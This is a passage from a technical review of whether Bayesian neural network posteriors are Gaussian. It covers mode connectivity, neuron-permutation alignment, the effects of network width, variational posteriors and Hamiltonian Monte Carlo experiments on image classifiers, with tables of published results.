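Other theorems establish exact connection for deep networks of any input dimension, but they require much wider networks. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) treats fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations and convex losses. If one hidden layer is wide enough, the set of weights with a loss below any given level is connected, and all global minima lie in a single valley. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* reaches the same conclusion when the first hidden layer has at least one more neuron than there are training examples and the later layers get steadily narrower.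 For 50,000 CIFAR images, that first layer alone would have about 154 million weights, about 90 times as many as ResNet-164.

Both papers also find that these sets are unbounded, which is impossible with weight decay because the penalty grows without limit. The theorems therefore describe only the likelihood, and a Gaussian prior could still create barriers between solutions that the likelihood connects. Freeman and Bruna similarly note that regularisation drastically changes which sets are connected in deep linear networks.

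*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes singular Fisher matrices as a natural source of continuous low-loss sets. This singularity explains why a valley extends in some direction, but not why it reaches another trained network. For example, when a model's slope is the product of two weights and the best slope is 1, the valley has a flat direction at every point, but its two branches are separate.

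### Networks trained with different settings

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights might end up in the same valley because they went through the same training. To test this, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change:

- a batch size of 4,000 instead of 100
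- the Adam optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent
- a different learning-rate schedule
- a hundredth of the weight decay
- a larger spread of starting weights
- no data augmentation

They found a high-accuracy path of two straight segments from the reference network to every variant within a few passes over the data. But some of these networks belong to different posteriors, because they were trained with different weight decay. By the usual conversion, the reference network's weight decay of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.2 for each weight, while the variant with weaker weight decay has one of 2. A path between these two networks shows that they are connected in the likelihood, but no single prior makes both of them natural modes.

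The pattern also appears outside image classification. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a high loss barrier on the straight line between two networks trained to solve a physics problem, and a Bezier curve between them along which the loss is flat.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, ask whether solutions stay connected when restricted to those that a particular optimiser prefers. They compare AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. Earlier work showed that if AdamW converges, the largest absolute weight is bounded. Muon bounds the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. AdamW's weight decay would therefore correspond to a prior closer to a uniform distribution on a box, rather than the Gaussian prior that ordinary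 weight decay implies.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer that fit the data exactly, they prove that each optimiser's set of solutions is connected if the network is wide enough. They also construct a data set on which the AdamW and Muon solutions for two-neuron networks are in separate pieces of the zero-loss set, and any path between them reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½. This counterexample uses a tiny network and does not show that the optimisers end up in separate regions in practice.

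In experiments with pairs of GPT-2 language models of about 30 million weights, the two networks' neurons and other symmetric parts were first matched up. Validation loss then rose by 0.18 to 0.45 along the straight line between the networks, and by 0.01 to 0.06 along a path with one trained bend. Models trained with AdamW and Muon could also be joined this way.

A loss increase of 0.06 is small by the standards of language-model training, but it can mean a large drop in the posterior. Each model trained on about 983 million tokens of text, so if each token counts as one observation, the log-likelihood falls by about 59 million nats. A typical draw from a Gaussian posterior would fall below the peak by half the number of weights, or about 15 million nats, so the drop along this path is about four times as large. The estimate is rough, since the loss comes from validation text and the models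 had probably not reached a mode.

### The volume around a path

A curve has no volume and therefore zero probability, so the relevant quantity is the probability in a tube around it. Near position t, this is roughly the density on the curve times the volume of a cross-section of the posterior at t. With 1.7 million weights, small changes in width can change that volume enormously. If the valley is 0.05% wider in every direction at the middle of the ResNet-164 curve than at its ends, the extra volume makes up for the whole 900-nat drop in log density. If it is 1% narrower in every direction, the middle loses another 17,000 nats. Measuring the loss along the curve does not distinguish these cases.

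A low-loss curve could therefore run through a passage so narrow that a sampler would almost never find it, or through the broadest part of the posterior. In the two-weight product, for example, the likelihood is constant along the valley floor, but the valley narrows as the weights grow.

Experiments with fitted Gaussians show a similar discrepancy. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (2026) interpolates between approximate posteriors for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each of which gives every weight an independent Gaussian. Along the path, it evaluates both the single network at the Gaussian's centre and the Bayesian model average over networks sampled around that centre. Making the networks wider lowered the barrier for the central network, but the barrier for the average remained large. Unlike the 2018 curves, these paths have no trained bend, but they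 show that a good network at the centre does not guarantee good networks around it.

### Sampling along a path

Garipov and colleagues suggested that samplers could use the low-loss curves to move between modes. A first attempt in 2020 ran a sampler in the plane through the three weight vectors that define a curve. Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, point out that little of such a plane has low loss. If the curve has more bends, the flat space through its defining vectors has more dimensions, and the sampler wastes more time.

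They instead sample in a *tunnel* around the path. One coordinate gives the position along the path, and the others give the distance from it in perpendicular directions. The path is trained much like Garipov's, except that its ends can also move.

The change of coordinates can distort the prior. A uniform prior on t puts too much probability where the curve moves slowly, because many values of t land close together there. Sampling position by arc length corrects this. Bends in the path also raise the prior density on the inside of the curve and lower it on the outside. An exact correction would need the full change in volume, which takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so Dold and colleagues correct only for the speed. Their prior is therefore centred on the path and is not the usual Gaussian on all the weights.

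They tested the method on regression networks with three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. The scores are average log densities at the test values, and the full sampler is the one Sommer and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Full sampling | Plane through a curve | Tunnel, 2 dimensions | Tunnel, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Bike sharing | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
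| Concrete | 0.09 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Energy | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| Yacht | 2.90 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

The tunnel did better than the plane on four of the five datasets. The yacht scores varied widely between data splits. Dold and colleagues also report large gains over an ensemble of separately trained networks, but that comparison is weak because the ensemble's noise level was probably never fitted. The ensemble scored between −0.91 and −1.09 on every dataset, and a predictive standard deviation of 1 would give about −0.92 even with perfect predictions.

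During training on synthetic data, the path's length grew with the square root of the number of training steps, as it would if the vectors defining it moved randomly in a region of constant loss. Strong weight decay stopped the growth. These results indirectly suggest that the low-loss region is broad as well as long, and that the prior limits its size more than the data do.

But 20 dimensions are few for a network with about 660 weights, the size used for the airfoil data. On those data, the 20-dimensional tunnel closed 43% of the gap between the plane and full sampling, and on the energy data it closed only 19%. A large part of what full sampling finds therefore lies outside those 20 dimensions.

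## Straight paths after reordering neurons or widening

Low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers have to curve, because the loss on the straight line between them rises above that of guessing. One possible reason is that the two networks have their hidden neurons in different orders, which doesn't affect the function either network computes. If the networks are otherwise essentially the same, the posterior could still be fairly simple, with one bowl of low loss for each ordering. The posterior might be Gaussian within each bowl, as in a tanh network with no more neurons than it needs.

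### The conjecture

Researchers first found straight low-loss paths between networks that shared the start of their training. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and finished training the copies on differently ordered data. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, copies that branch from a common early checkpoint can end up joined by a straight line of low loss, a property called linear mode connectivity. The shared early steps presumably fix each neuron's role, so the copies' neurons stay in the same order.

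In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order is also the main cause of loss barriers between networks trained from different initialisations. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) gave an informal version of the conjecture, in which most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose members' neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) summarises the conjecture in a stronger form, in which the reordered solutions lie in a single, approximately convex basin. The stronger form is the one that would help the case for a Gaussian posterior. A convex loss never curves downwards along any straight line, but experimenters test only the lines between trained networks.

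### Matching neurons by their weights

Testing the conjecture requires a way to find the right order of neurons. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, paired the neurons of two networks whose outputs on training images were most strongly correlated, then trained a curve between the paired networks. Networks along these curves were more accurate than networks along curves trained without pairing.

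Ainsworth and colleagues introduced a faster method that needs no data. Call the networks A and B. The aim is to reorder B's hidden neurons so that the squared distance between the two weight vectors is as small as possible. Reordering leaves the length of B's weight vector unchanged, so this is the same as making the dot product of the two vectors as large as possible. The algorithm, called weight matching, works on one layer at a time:

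1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the other layers fixed.
3. For every neuron in A's layer and every neuron in B's, compute a score: the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms do quickly, and reorder B's layer to match.
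5. Go through the other layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose A computes 2·tanh(x) − tanh(3x), so its two neurons have incoming and outgoing weights (1, 2) and (3, −1). Let B's neurons be (2.8, −1.1) and (1.1, 1.9). A's first neuron scores 0.6 with B's first and 4.9 with B's second. A's second neuron scores 9.5 with B's first and 1.4 with B's second. The scores total 2.0 in the existing order and 14.4 in the swapped order, so the algorithm swaps B's neurons, and the squared distance between the networks falls from 24.9 to 0.07.

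The swap changes the network halfway between A and B. At x = 0.2, A outputs −0.14 and B outputs −0.15. Averaging their weights in the original order gives a network that outputs +0.34, while averaging them after the swap gives one that outputs −0.15.

With several hidden layers, the algorithm always stops, because no step can lower the total and the number of orderings is finite, but it may not stop at the best ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the full problem is NP-hard and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the best one. They also tried training the ordering directly to lower the loss at the midpoint, which worked best but took far more computing time.

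### Width, variance and a counterexample

The conjecture holds best for very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) recounts that on CIFAR-10, reordering lowered the barrier enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times. A ResNet-20 that wide has about 274 million weights for 50,000 training images. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the reordering of Ainsworth and colleagues lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

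Part of the remaining barrier arises because matched neurons are similar but not identical. If two neurons' outputs have equal variance and correlation r, their average has (1 + r)/2 of that variance, or 75% when r = 0.5. This reduction compounds from layer to layer. As Baturin notes, Keller Jordan and colleagues showed that this variance collapse can persist after matching, and proposed renormalising the neurons' outputs to repair it.

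If networks B and C are each reordered to match A, the three share a single basin only if the line between the reordered B and the reordered C also has low loss. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an analysis suggesting that orderings found by weight matching carry over from pair to pair better than orderings trained on the loss, which may fit one line too closely.

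Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering of neurons connects by a low-loss line. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that gradient descent finds, because gradient descent doesn't produce this pair in practice. But the posterior includes every set of weights that fits the data, whether or not an optimiser would reach it, so the pair is an objection to using the conjecture to describe the posterior. Nobody has measured how much posterior probability such solutions have.

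### Transformers need rotations

In a transformer, reordering neurons alone is not enough. Each layer reads a list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. With a suitable normalisation, one can rotate this list as a vector and adjust every layer's weights to compensate, without changing the function the network computes. Theus and colleagues therefore searched over rotations as well as orderings, first by weight matching and then by gradient descent on the loss of networks near the middle of the line.

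Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, added the invertible matrices that cancel inside each attention head and adjusted both networks instead of one. The table shows the barrier in held-out loss, in nats per image or per text token.

| Networks | No alignment | Weight matching | Best trained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
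| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-100 (Theus and colleagues) | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

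When Theus and colleagues replaced the rotations with reorderings in the CIFAR-10 networks, the trained alignment left a barrier of 0.45. Weight matching barely lowered the barrier for the large pretrained models. Li and Shen also report that the barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size, so size alone does not determine the barrier.

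Rotations also change what the result means for the posterior because, unlike neuron swaps, they can be made gradually. One can rotate network B gradually at constant loss, then move along the straight line to A. Apart from the reordering of heads and hidden neurons, a straight path after rotation is therefore a bent path in the original weights. The rotations of a list of 256 numbers, the size in the small image transformers, form a family with about 32,000 dimensions, so each solution belongs to a large connected surface of equivalent solutions, unlike a Gaussian bowl around one point.

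### Width without reordering

Ito and colleagues then trained pairs of wide networks, averaged their weights without reordering the neurons, and measured the test loss after adjusting the confidence of the predictions. The table compares the barrier at the midpoint with and without weight matching.

| Network and data | Width | Barrier without reordering | Barrier after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
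| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four cases the barrier was lower without matching. Reordering one network at random before averaging did no harm either.

Ito and colleagues trace the effect to weight decay, which leaves each layer's weight matrix with low rank, meaning that the layer responds to only a few directions of its input. In a wide layer, the directions that A uses are nearly perpendicular to those that B uses. A's weights then ignore B's signals, and B's weights ignore A's, so the averaged network runs both side by side. For a ReLU network without biases, the output of layer ℓ at the midpoint is

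(½)^ℓ · (A's output at layer ℓ + B's output at layer ℓ)

So the final output is proportional to the output of an ensemble of the two networks. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the ranks rose and the effect disappeared.

A straight low-loss path between A and B therefore doesn't show that they are the same solution. They can be quite different, with the loss staying low between them because a wide layer has room for both. Different orderings of the same network also need not sit in separate bowls. If A has a low-loss line to B and another to a shuffled copy of B, the two lines form a low-loss path between two orderings of B.

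The need to adjust confidence matters more for the posterior than for accuracy. In a five-layer network, the formula gives a midpoint output that is 1/16 of the ensemble's average. Suppose the ensemble scores the correct class 8 above each of nine wrong classes, for a loss of 0.003. At the midpoint the lead is 0.5, so the predicted label is the same, but the loss is 1.87. Over 50,000 images, the log-likelihood drops by about 93,000 nats. Dividing the scores by a fitted constant, called a temperature, corrects this, but it is equivalent to multiplying the output layer's weights by a number, which moves the network off the straight line. Jordan's repair also moves it off the line. The low calibrated barriers in the table therefore apply to a bent path near the line.

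### Networks with built-in neuron identities

If the freedom to reorder neurons causes the trouble, one could try to remove it from the architecture. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers in which some of each neuron's weights are fixed at random values or masked out, so that swapping two neurons generally changes the function the network computes. They find that near-copies of a solution can survive. Images and hidden activations vary mainly in a small number of directions, and a neuron with no connection to one pixel can get the same information from correlated pixels. Two neurons may then be able to replace each other on all the data the network receives, differing only in how large their trainable weights have to be.

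Weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, penalizes that difference. If the prior has variance τ², a swap that raises the sum of squared weights by Δ lowers the log posterior by Δ/(2τ²) nats. With τ = 0.1, an increase of 0.2 lowers it by 10 nats, enough for one ordering to dominate. A much smaller increase leaves both orderings with substantial probability, so the posterior keeps several bowls even though no exact symmetry remains.

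The penalty for swapping two neurons depends on the smallest gap between the fixed parts of any two neurons. For m neurons whose inputs vary in k directions, the guaranteed gap shrinks like m^(−2/k). With 512 neurons, m^(−2/k) is 0.88 for k = 100 and 0.000004 for k = 1. If the fixed weights are large enough and the inputs varied enough, each neuron takes the same role in every run, and straight paths can appear without matching neurons between runs. But then the trainable part is relatively small, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a two-layer network cannot approximate certain functions well.

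### From single networks to approximate posteriors

A Bayesian prediction averages over many networks, so a line of good single networks is only part of the question. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, carried the conjecture over to variational posteriors, in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian. They trained two such posteriors from different random starts and moved from one to the other by changing every mean and every standard deviation at a constant rate. (Mixing draws from the two posteriors would show no barrier, but only because no draw would ever come from the region between them.)

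Their matching algorithm adds a term to weight matching so that paired neurons have similar standard deviations as well as similar means. Without matching, the model average predicted much worse in the middle of the path. After matching, the barrier vanished for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost vanished for ResNet-20. Widening the ResNet lowered its barrier only after matching.

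That left two possibilities for unmatched ResNets. Either their mean networks remained badly connected, or width connected the means but something else worsened the average over sampled networks. Keumseo Ryum and Joonhyuk Kang distinguished between these in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*. They trained six variational posteriors for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at each of four widths (1, 8, 16 and 32 times normal) and interpolated between the two posteriors in each of three pairs. At 25 points along each path, they compared the network at the means with the average of 128 sampled networks, fitting a temperature for each.

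Widening the networks lowered the barrier only for the mean network. At 32 times normal width, the mean network and the average were about equally accurate at the ends of the path, but at the midpoint the average was less than half as accurate as the mean network.

### Why the noise wins at the midpoint

A sampled layer multiplies its input by the mean weights plus random noise. Ryum and Kang compared the energy (the sum of squares) of the signal from the mean weights with the energy of the noise.

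A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the mechanism. A's mean weights copy the first input to the first output and ignore the second input. B's copy the second input to the second output and ignore the first input. A's usual input is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). Every weight has noise with standard deviation 0.1.

- At A, the output is (1, 0). The signal energy is 1 and the noise energy is 0.02, a ratio of 0.02.
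- At the midpoint, the weights are the average of the two matrices, and the input is proportional to (1, 1). The output is (½, ½), so the signal energy is ½. The input has twice the energy, so the noise energy is 0.04, and the ratio is 0.08.

The noise is four times as strong relative to the signal because the signal's energy is halved twice. Each matrix responds to only half of the input's energy, and averaging two perpendicular outputs halves the energy again. A normalisation layer can restore the signal's size, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor.

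In the trained networks, the median ratio between midpoint and endpoints was 2.75 at normal width, 3.72 at 8 times, 3.94 at 16 times and 3.81 at 32 times. The factor from averaging was close to 2 at every width. The factor from the half-ignored input grew from 1.44 to about 1.9, because wide networks use nearly perpendicular input directions. In Ito's account, these nearly perpendicular directions also connect the mean networks, so they lower the barrier between mean networks while maintaining the one between trained networks. After neuron matching, both factors should approach 1, which fits the small barriers that Rossi and colleagues found.

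Four times the energy means twice the standard deviation, so Ryum and Kang tested the explanation by doubling the standard deviations at the endpoints. At 32 times normal width, the endpoints then lost about as much accuracy as the midpoint. At 16 times normal width, the midpoint still lost 15 percentage points more, so the noise within single layers does not explain everything at that width.

Their remedy multiplies all the standard deviations at position τ along the path by

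c(τ) = (1 − τ)² + τ²

which is 1 at both ends, 0.625 a quarter of the way along and ½ in the middle. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the noise ratio then never exceeds its value at the ends. The rescaling removed most of the barrier when each prediction had its own fitted temperature. Without temperatures it removed about half: the barrier fell from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times normal width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times.

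These are not true posteriors, and the data had almost no influence on their standard deviations. The standard deviations started at 0.01, and the typical one was 0.026 after training, compared with 0.1 for the prior. In two control runs with networks 16 times the normal width, updating the standard deviations with only the pull towards the prior gave almost the same value. Their final size therefore probably reflects how long training ran. Independent Gaussians also ignore the correlations that let weights in a real posterior vary together without spoiling the function. The size of the barrier could be quite different in an exact posterior.

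### What a straight path implies about a Gaussian bowl

If the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks, they are not separate posterior peaks with a deep valley along that line. The region around them may still not be Gaussian, and a perfectly constant loss along the line is evidence against an isolated Gaussian peak. A convex loss with the same minimal value at two different points is constant on the segment between them. Its curvature along the segment is then zero, so any Gaussian shape in that direction comes from the prior, as in regression with more weights than observations.

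With weight decay, a convex loss has only one minimum, as in logistic regression, because the penalty is quadratic. Two fully trained networks in the same convex basin would therefore have identical weights after their neurons are reordered to match. Matched networks remain some distance apart, so either training stops well short of the minimum or the basin is not convex. The absence of a barrier on the straight line between them is consistent with both explanations.

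Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found a hint that trained networks are not at the best point in their neighbourhood. They matched 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16 times normal width and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 0.07 points for unmatched pairs and did not change when they moved the networks the same distance in a random direction. Moving the full distance to the partner in a random direction changed accuracy only slightly, as expected if the loss is nearly flat in most directions. But a gain in test accuracy does not show where the posterior density peaks.

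The log density of a Gaussian is quadratic, so adding a given amount of random noise to the weights lowers it by the same average amount everywhere. The wide, unmatched ResNets of Ryum and Kang appear to violate this, since noise that was almost harmless at the ends of the straight path ruined the networks' predictions in the middle. One Gaussian therefore seems unable to cover the whole path.

The other prediction is that the log density should be higher midway between two independent posterior draws than at the draws themselves. In a d-dimensional Gaussian, the draws are typically about d/2 nats below the peak and their midpoint about d/4, so the rise should be about d/4 nats, or about 67,000 for a ResNet-20 of normal width. Finding a rise of that size would be much stronger evidence for a Gaussian posterior than finding a line with no barrier. Checking for it requires networks sampled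 from the posterior, not networks that an optimiser has pushed towards a mode.

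## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on an image classifier

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes the most computationally intensive attempt to draw networks from the posterior of a real image classifier. The paper uses HMC because HMC samples the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Samplers that use a small batch of images at each step need less computation but have a built-in bias.

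### How the sampler works and what it cost

HMC treats the weight vector w as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian entry per weight. It then simulates the motion in steps of size Δ, where f is the log posterior density:

m ← m + (Δ/2)·∇f(w)

w ← w + Δ·m

m ← m + (Δ/2)·∇f(w)

The particle speeds up as the density rises and slows down as it falls. After many steps it reaches a new position w′ with momentum m′, and the sampler accepts w′ as the next draw with probability

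min( 1, exp( f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖² ) )

If the sampler rejects a proposal, it keeps w. A perfect simulation would conserve f − ½‖m‖², so the sampler would accept every proposal. Rejections correct for the error caused by the finite step size. In a short test, the average acceptance rate was 72% with Δ = 0.00001 and 12.5% with Δ = 0.0005.

The simulated time for each draw was π/2 times the prior standard deviation. In a direction where the posterior is the same as the prior, the particle oscillates with a period of 2π times that standard deviation. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random initial momentum, so it is independent of the old position. With a prior variance of 1/5, the simulated time is 0.702, which takes 70,248 steps. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set.

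Izmailov and colleagues also changed the network so that its loss converts directly to a log posterior density. They replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which rescales each image's activations separately, so the likelihood has one factor per image. They used no data augmentation, and they replaced ReLU with the smooth activation function Swish, which raised the acceptance rate. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images so that each of 512 TPU chips (Google's machine learning processors) held 80 images.

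They ran three chains from different random starting points, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. This took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million, passes over the data, compared with 500 for one ordinary training run in the same study. Their table of settings lists 50 million, which matches the count for the kept draws alone. Each draw took about an hour.

### Chains that agree on predictions but not on weights

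Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat, without the final square root, for every weight and for every predicted class probability on the test images. With three chains of 240 draws, this version reaches 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chain averages is about 0.28 times the spread within a chain. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, and for 98% in a second network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. R-hat was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions of weights.

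For the same amount of computation, two or three chains also gave only slightly better predictions than a single longer one.

Most weights had posterior standard deviations close to the prior's 0.45, as in wide regression networks. Normalisation explains part of this, because the length of a filter's weight vector hardly affects the output and so keeps nearly its prior distribution. But variation in length alone cannot give single weights this much spread, so the filter's direction must also vary widely.

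### Three peaks in one slice

To see the shape of the region that a chain explores, Izmailov and colleagues took the first, 51st and 101st draws that they kept from one chain. They computed the log posterior density on a grid of points in the plane through these three weight vectors. Each draw appeared to lie in a separate peak. A plane through draws from three different chains also showed separate peaks, in a more regular and symmetric pattern.

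Every slice through a Gaussian has a single hump. If the posterior over the roughly 270,000 weights were Gaussian and the three draws were independent, the top of the hump would be near their average, about 90,000 nats above each draw. The grid gives the exact density up to a constant, so the conclusion that the posterior is non-Gaussian there does not require the sampler to have converged, but it does require the draws to be typical of the posterior.

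The slice through three chains is weaker evidence, because networks from different chains can have their neurons in different orders, which alone can produce separate peaks. Reordering is a less likely explanation for peaks within one chain. The text classifier also gives weaker evidence. It had many more weights than training reviews, and the prior dominated the plotted posterior, so the separate peaks appeared only in the likelihood.

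A connected region can show separate peaks in a slice. Suppose the posterior fills a thin tube around the curve (t, t², t³) in three dimensions, and the slice is the plane where the first and third coordinates are equal. The curve meets this plane only where t³ = t, at the points (−1, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A plot of the density on the plane therefore shows three separate peaks, although the tube connects them. If the tube has a standard deviation of 0.05, the log density halfway between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is about 13 nats lower than at those two points. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, a connecting path has far more directions in which to leave the plane.

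The chain's movement is better evidence that the three draws are connected. To cross a barrier along one direction, the particle needs enough momentum in that direction. A barrier of 10 nats requires a starting momentum of at least √20, or about 4.5 standard deviations, which occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 momentum draws. A barrier of 100 nats is practically impassable. The chain therefore probably moved between the three draws through a region of consistently high density.

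Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions whose networks make diverse predictions, and that a sampler can travel through them. They call this a stronger version of mode connectivity. Unlike a trained low-loss curve, a chain has no chosen endpoint, so it finds only routes with enough volume. They expect a Laplace approximation, or any other single Gaussian, to miss many good networks in such a region.

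The sampler seems to move this way more easily in wider networks. In experiments with ReLU networks, Kobialka and colleagues found that it recovered a greater variety of functions as width increased.

### The objection about mixing

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, argues that the chains did not sample the posterior properly. In his reading, the HMC networks generalised worse than networks from ordinary training, which should not happen with exact Bayesian updating. The chains' agreement in their predictions does not reassure him, because the posterior is a distribution over weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. He points to the large R-hat values for some weights and suggests that the chains jump rapidly between regions, spending too much time in small regions and too little in large ones.

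On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single trained network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 trained networks. HMC was also the most accurate method on CIFAR-100 and on a set of film reviews. None of the methods used data augmentation, which raises the accuracy of ordinary training.

HMC did worse on corrupted images. Averaged over 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, its accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as the single network's 71.0% and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

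Bayesian averaging is optimal only if the test data come from the distribution the model describes, so worse results than ordinary training on corrupted images do not prove that the sampler failed. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain how this can happen even with an exact posterior. The corner pixels of the MNIST digits are always black (value zero), so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect the training loss, and their posterior is exactly the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, whereas a posterior draw gives them random values. If noise then sets 100 of these pixels to 1 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, every first-layer neuron receives an extra random input with standard deviation 1.

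The same happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. To test this explanation, they gave first-layer weights a much smaller prior variance in those directions, and accuracy on shifted data improved. A fault in the sampler would not explain why changing the prior helped.

Bushnaq's proposed mechanism is also backwards. HMC's acceptance rule preserves the posterior, so a chain that moved freely between regions would visit each one in proportion to its probability, which already accounts for its volume. The problem arises when chains rarely move between regions.

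He is right that agreement in predictions cannot establish how much probability each region holds. Suppose one broad region holds 99% of the posterior, but all three chains start in narrower regions and stay there. Their predictions could still agree closely, with R-hat near 1. Izmailov and colleagues concede that undiscovered regions could in theory hold most of the probability. Their chains also disagreed somewhat. One chain gave a different label from the average of the other two on 6.0% of the test images.

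Large R-hat values for weights are also inconclusive, because chains in two reordered copies of the same region would produce them without harming the predictions. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider R-hat on weights uninformative when many weight settings compute the same function. They add that checks on predictions can make chains look more alike than they are, and that a good convergence test for such networks remains an open problem.

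In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues cast doubt on the posterior itself by reporting that Bayesian networks predicted well only with a *cold posterior*, the posterior density raised to the power 1/T with T below 1. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code on a ResNet-20 with batch normalisation. With data augmentation, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, the same change lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2%. This fits the difficulty of counting augmented images as observations, since T = 0.1 multiplies the log-likelihood by ten, as if each image counted ten times. It also sharpens the prior.

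### Ensembles and single Gaussians against HMC

The HMC draws also serve as a reference for methods that need less computation. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a method predicted the same label as HMC, and the average total variation distance between its predicted class probabilities and HMC's over the test images. The single Gaussian is a variational posterior with independent weights. Its means start at the weights of a trained network, and its prediction is the average over 50 draws.

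| Method | Test accuracy | Same label as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, compared with the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Single Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Langevin dynamics on small batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
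| The same with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

The chains themselves differ by 0.074, so a method could hardly be expected to come closer than that. Measured from the single network's 0.190, the Gaussian covered 47% of the distance to that floor, and the ensemble covered 65%. (The text of the study places ensembles ahead of the simpler small-batch samplers on this measure, but its table has them slightly behind.)

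An ensemble contains several modes but ignores their widths, while the Gaussian models the width of only one. On these figures, covering several modes brought the predictions closer to HMC. This is weak evidence about Gaussians in general, because the theorem's Gaussian has a full covariance matrix and the one tested treats all the weights as independent. The study did not test a Gaussian with correlated weights.

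An ensemble need not match the posterior, because it gives each trained network the same weight regardless of the volume around it. Rügamer identifies an exception in which a correctly specified ReLU network has no spare hidden units and infinite data, so every ensemble member and every posterior draw computes the true function. A residual network with spare units and 40,960 images is far from that case.

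### Samplers at larger scale

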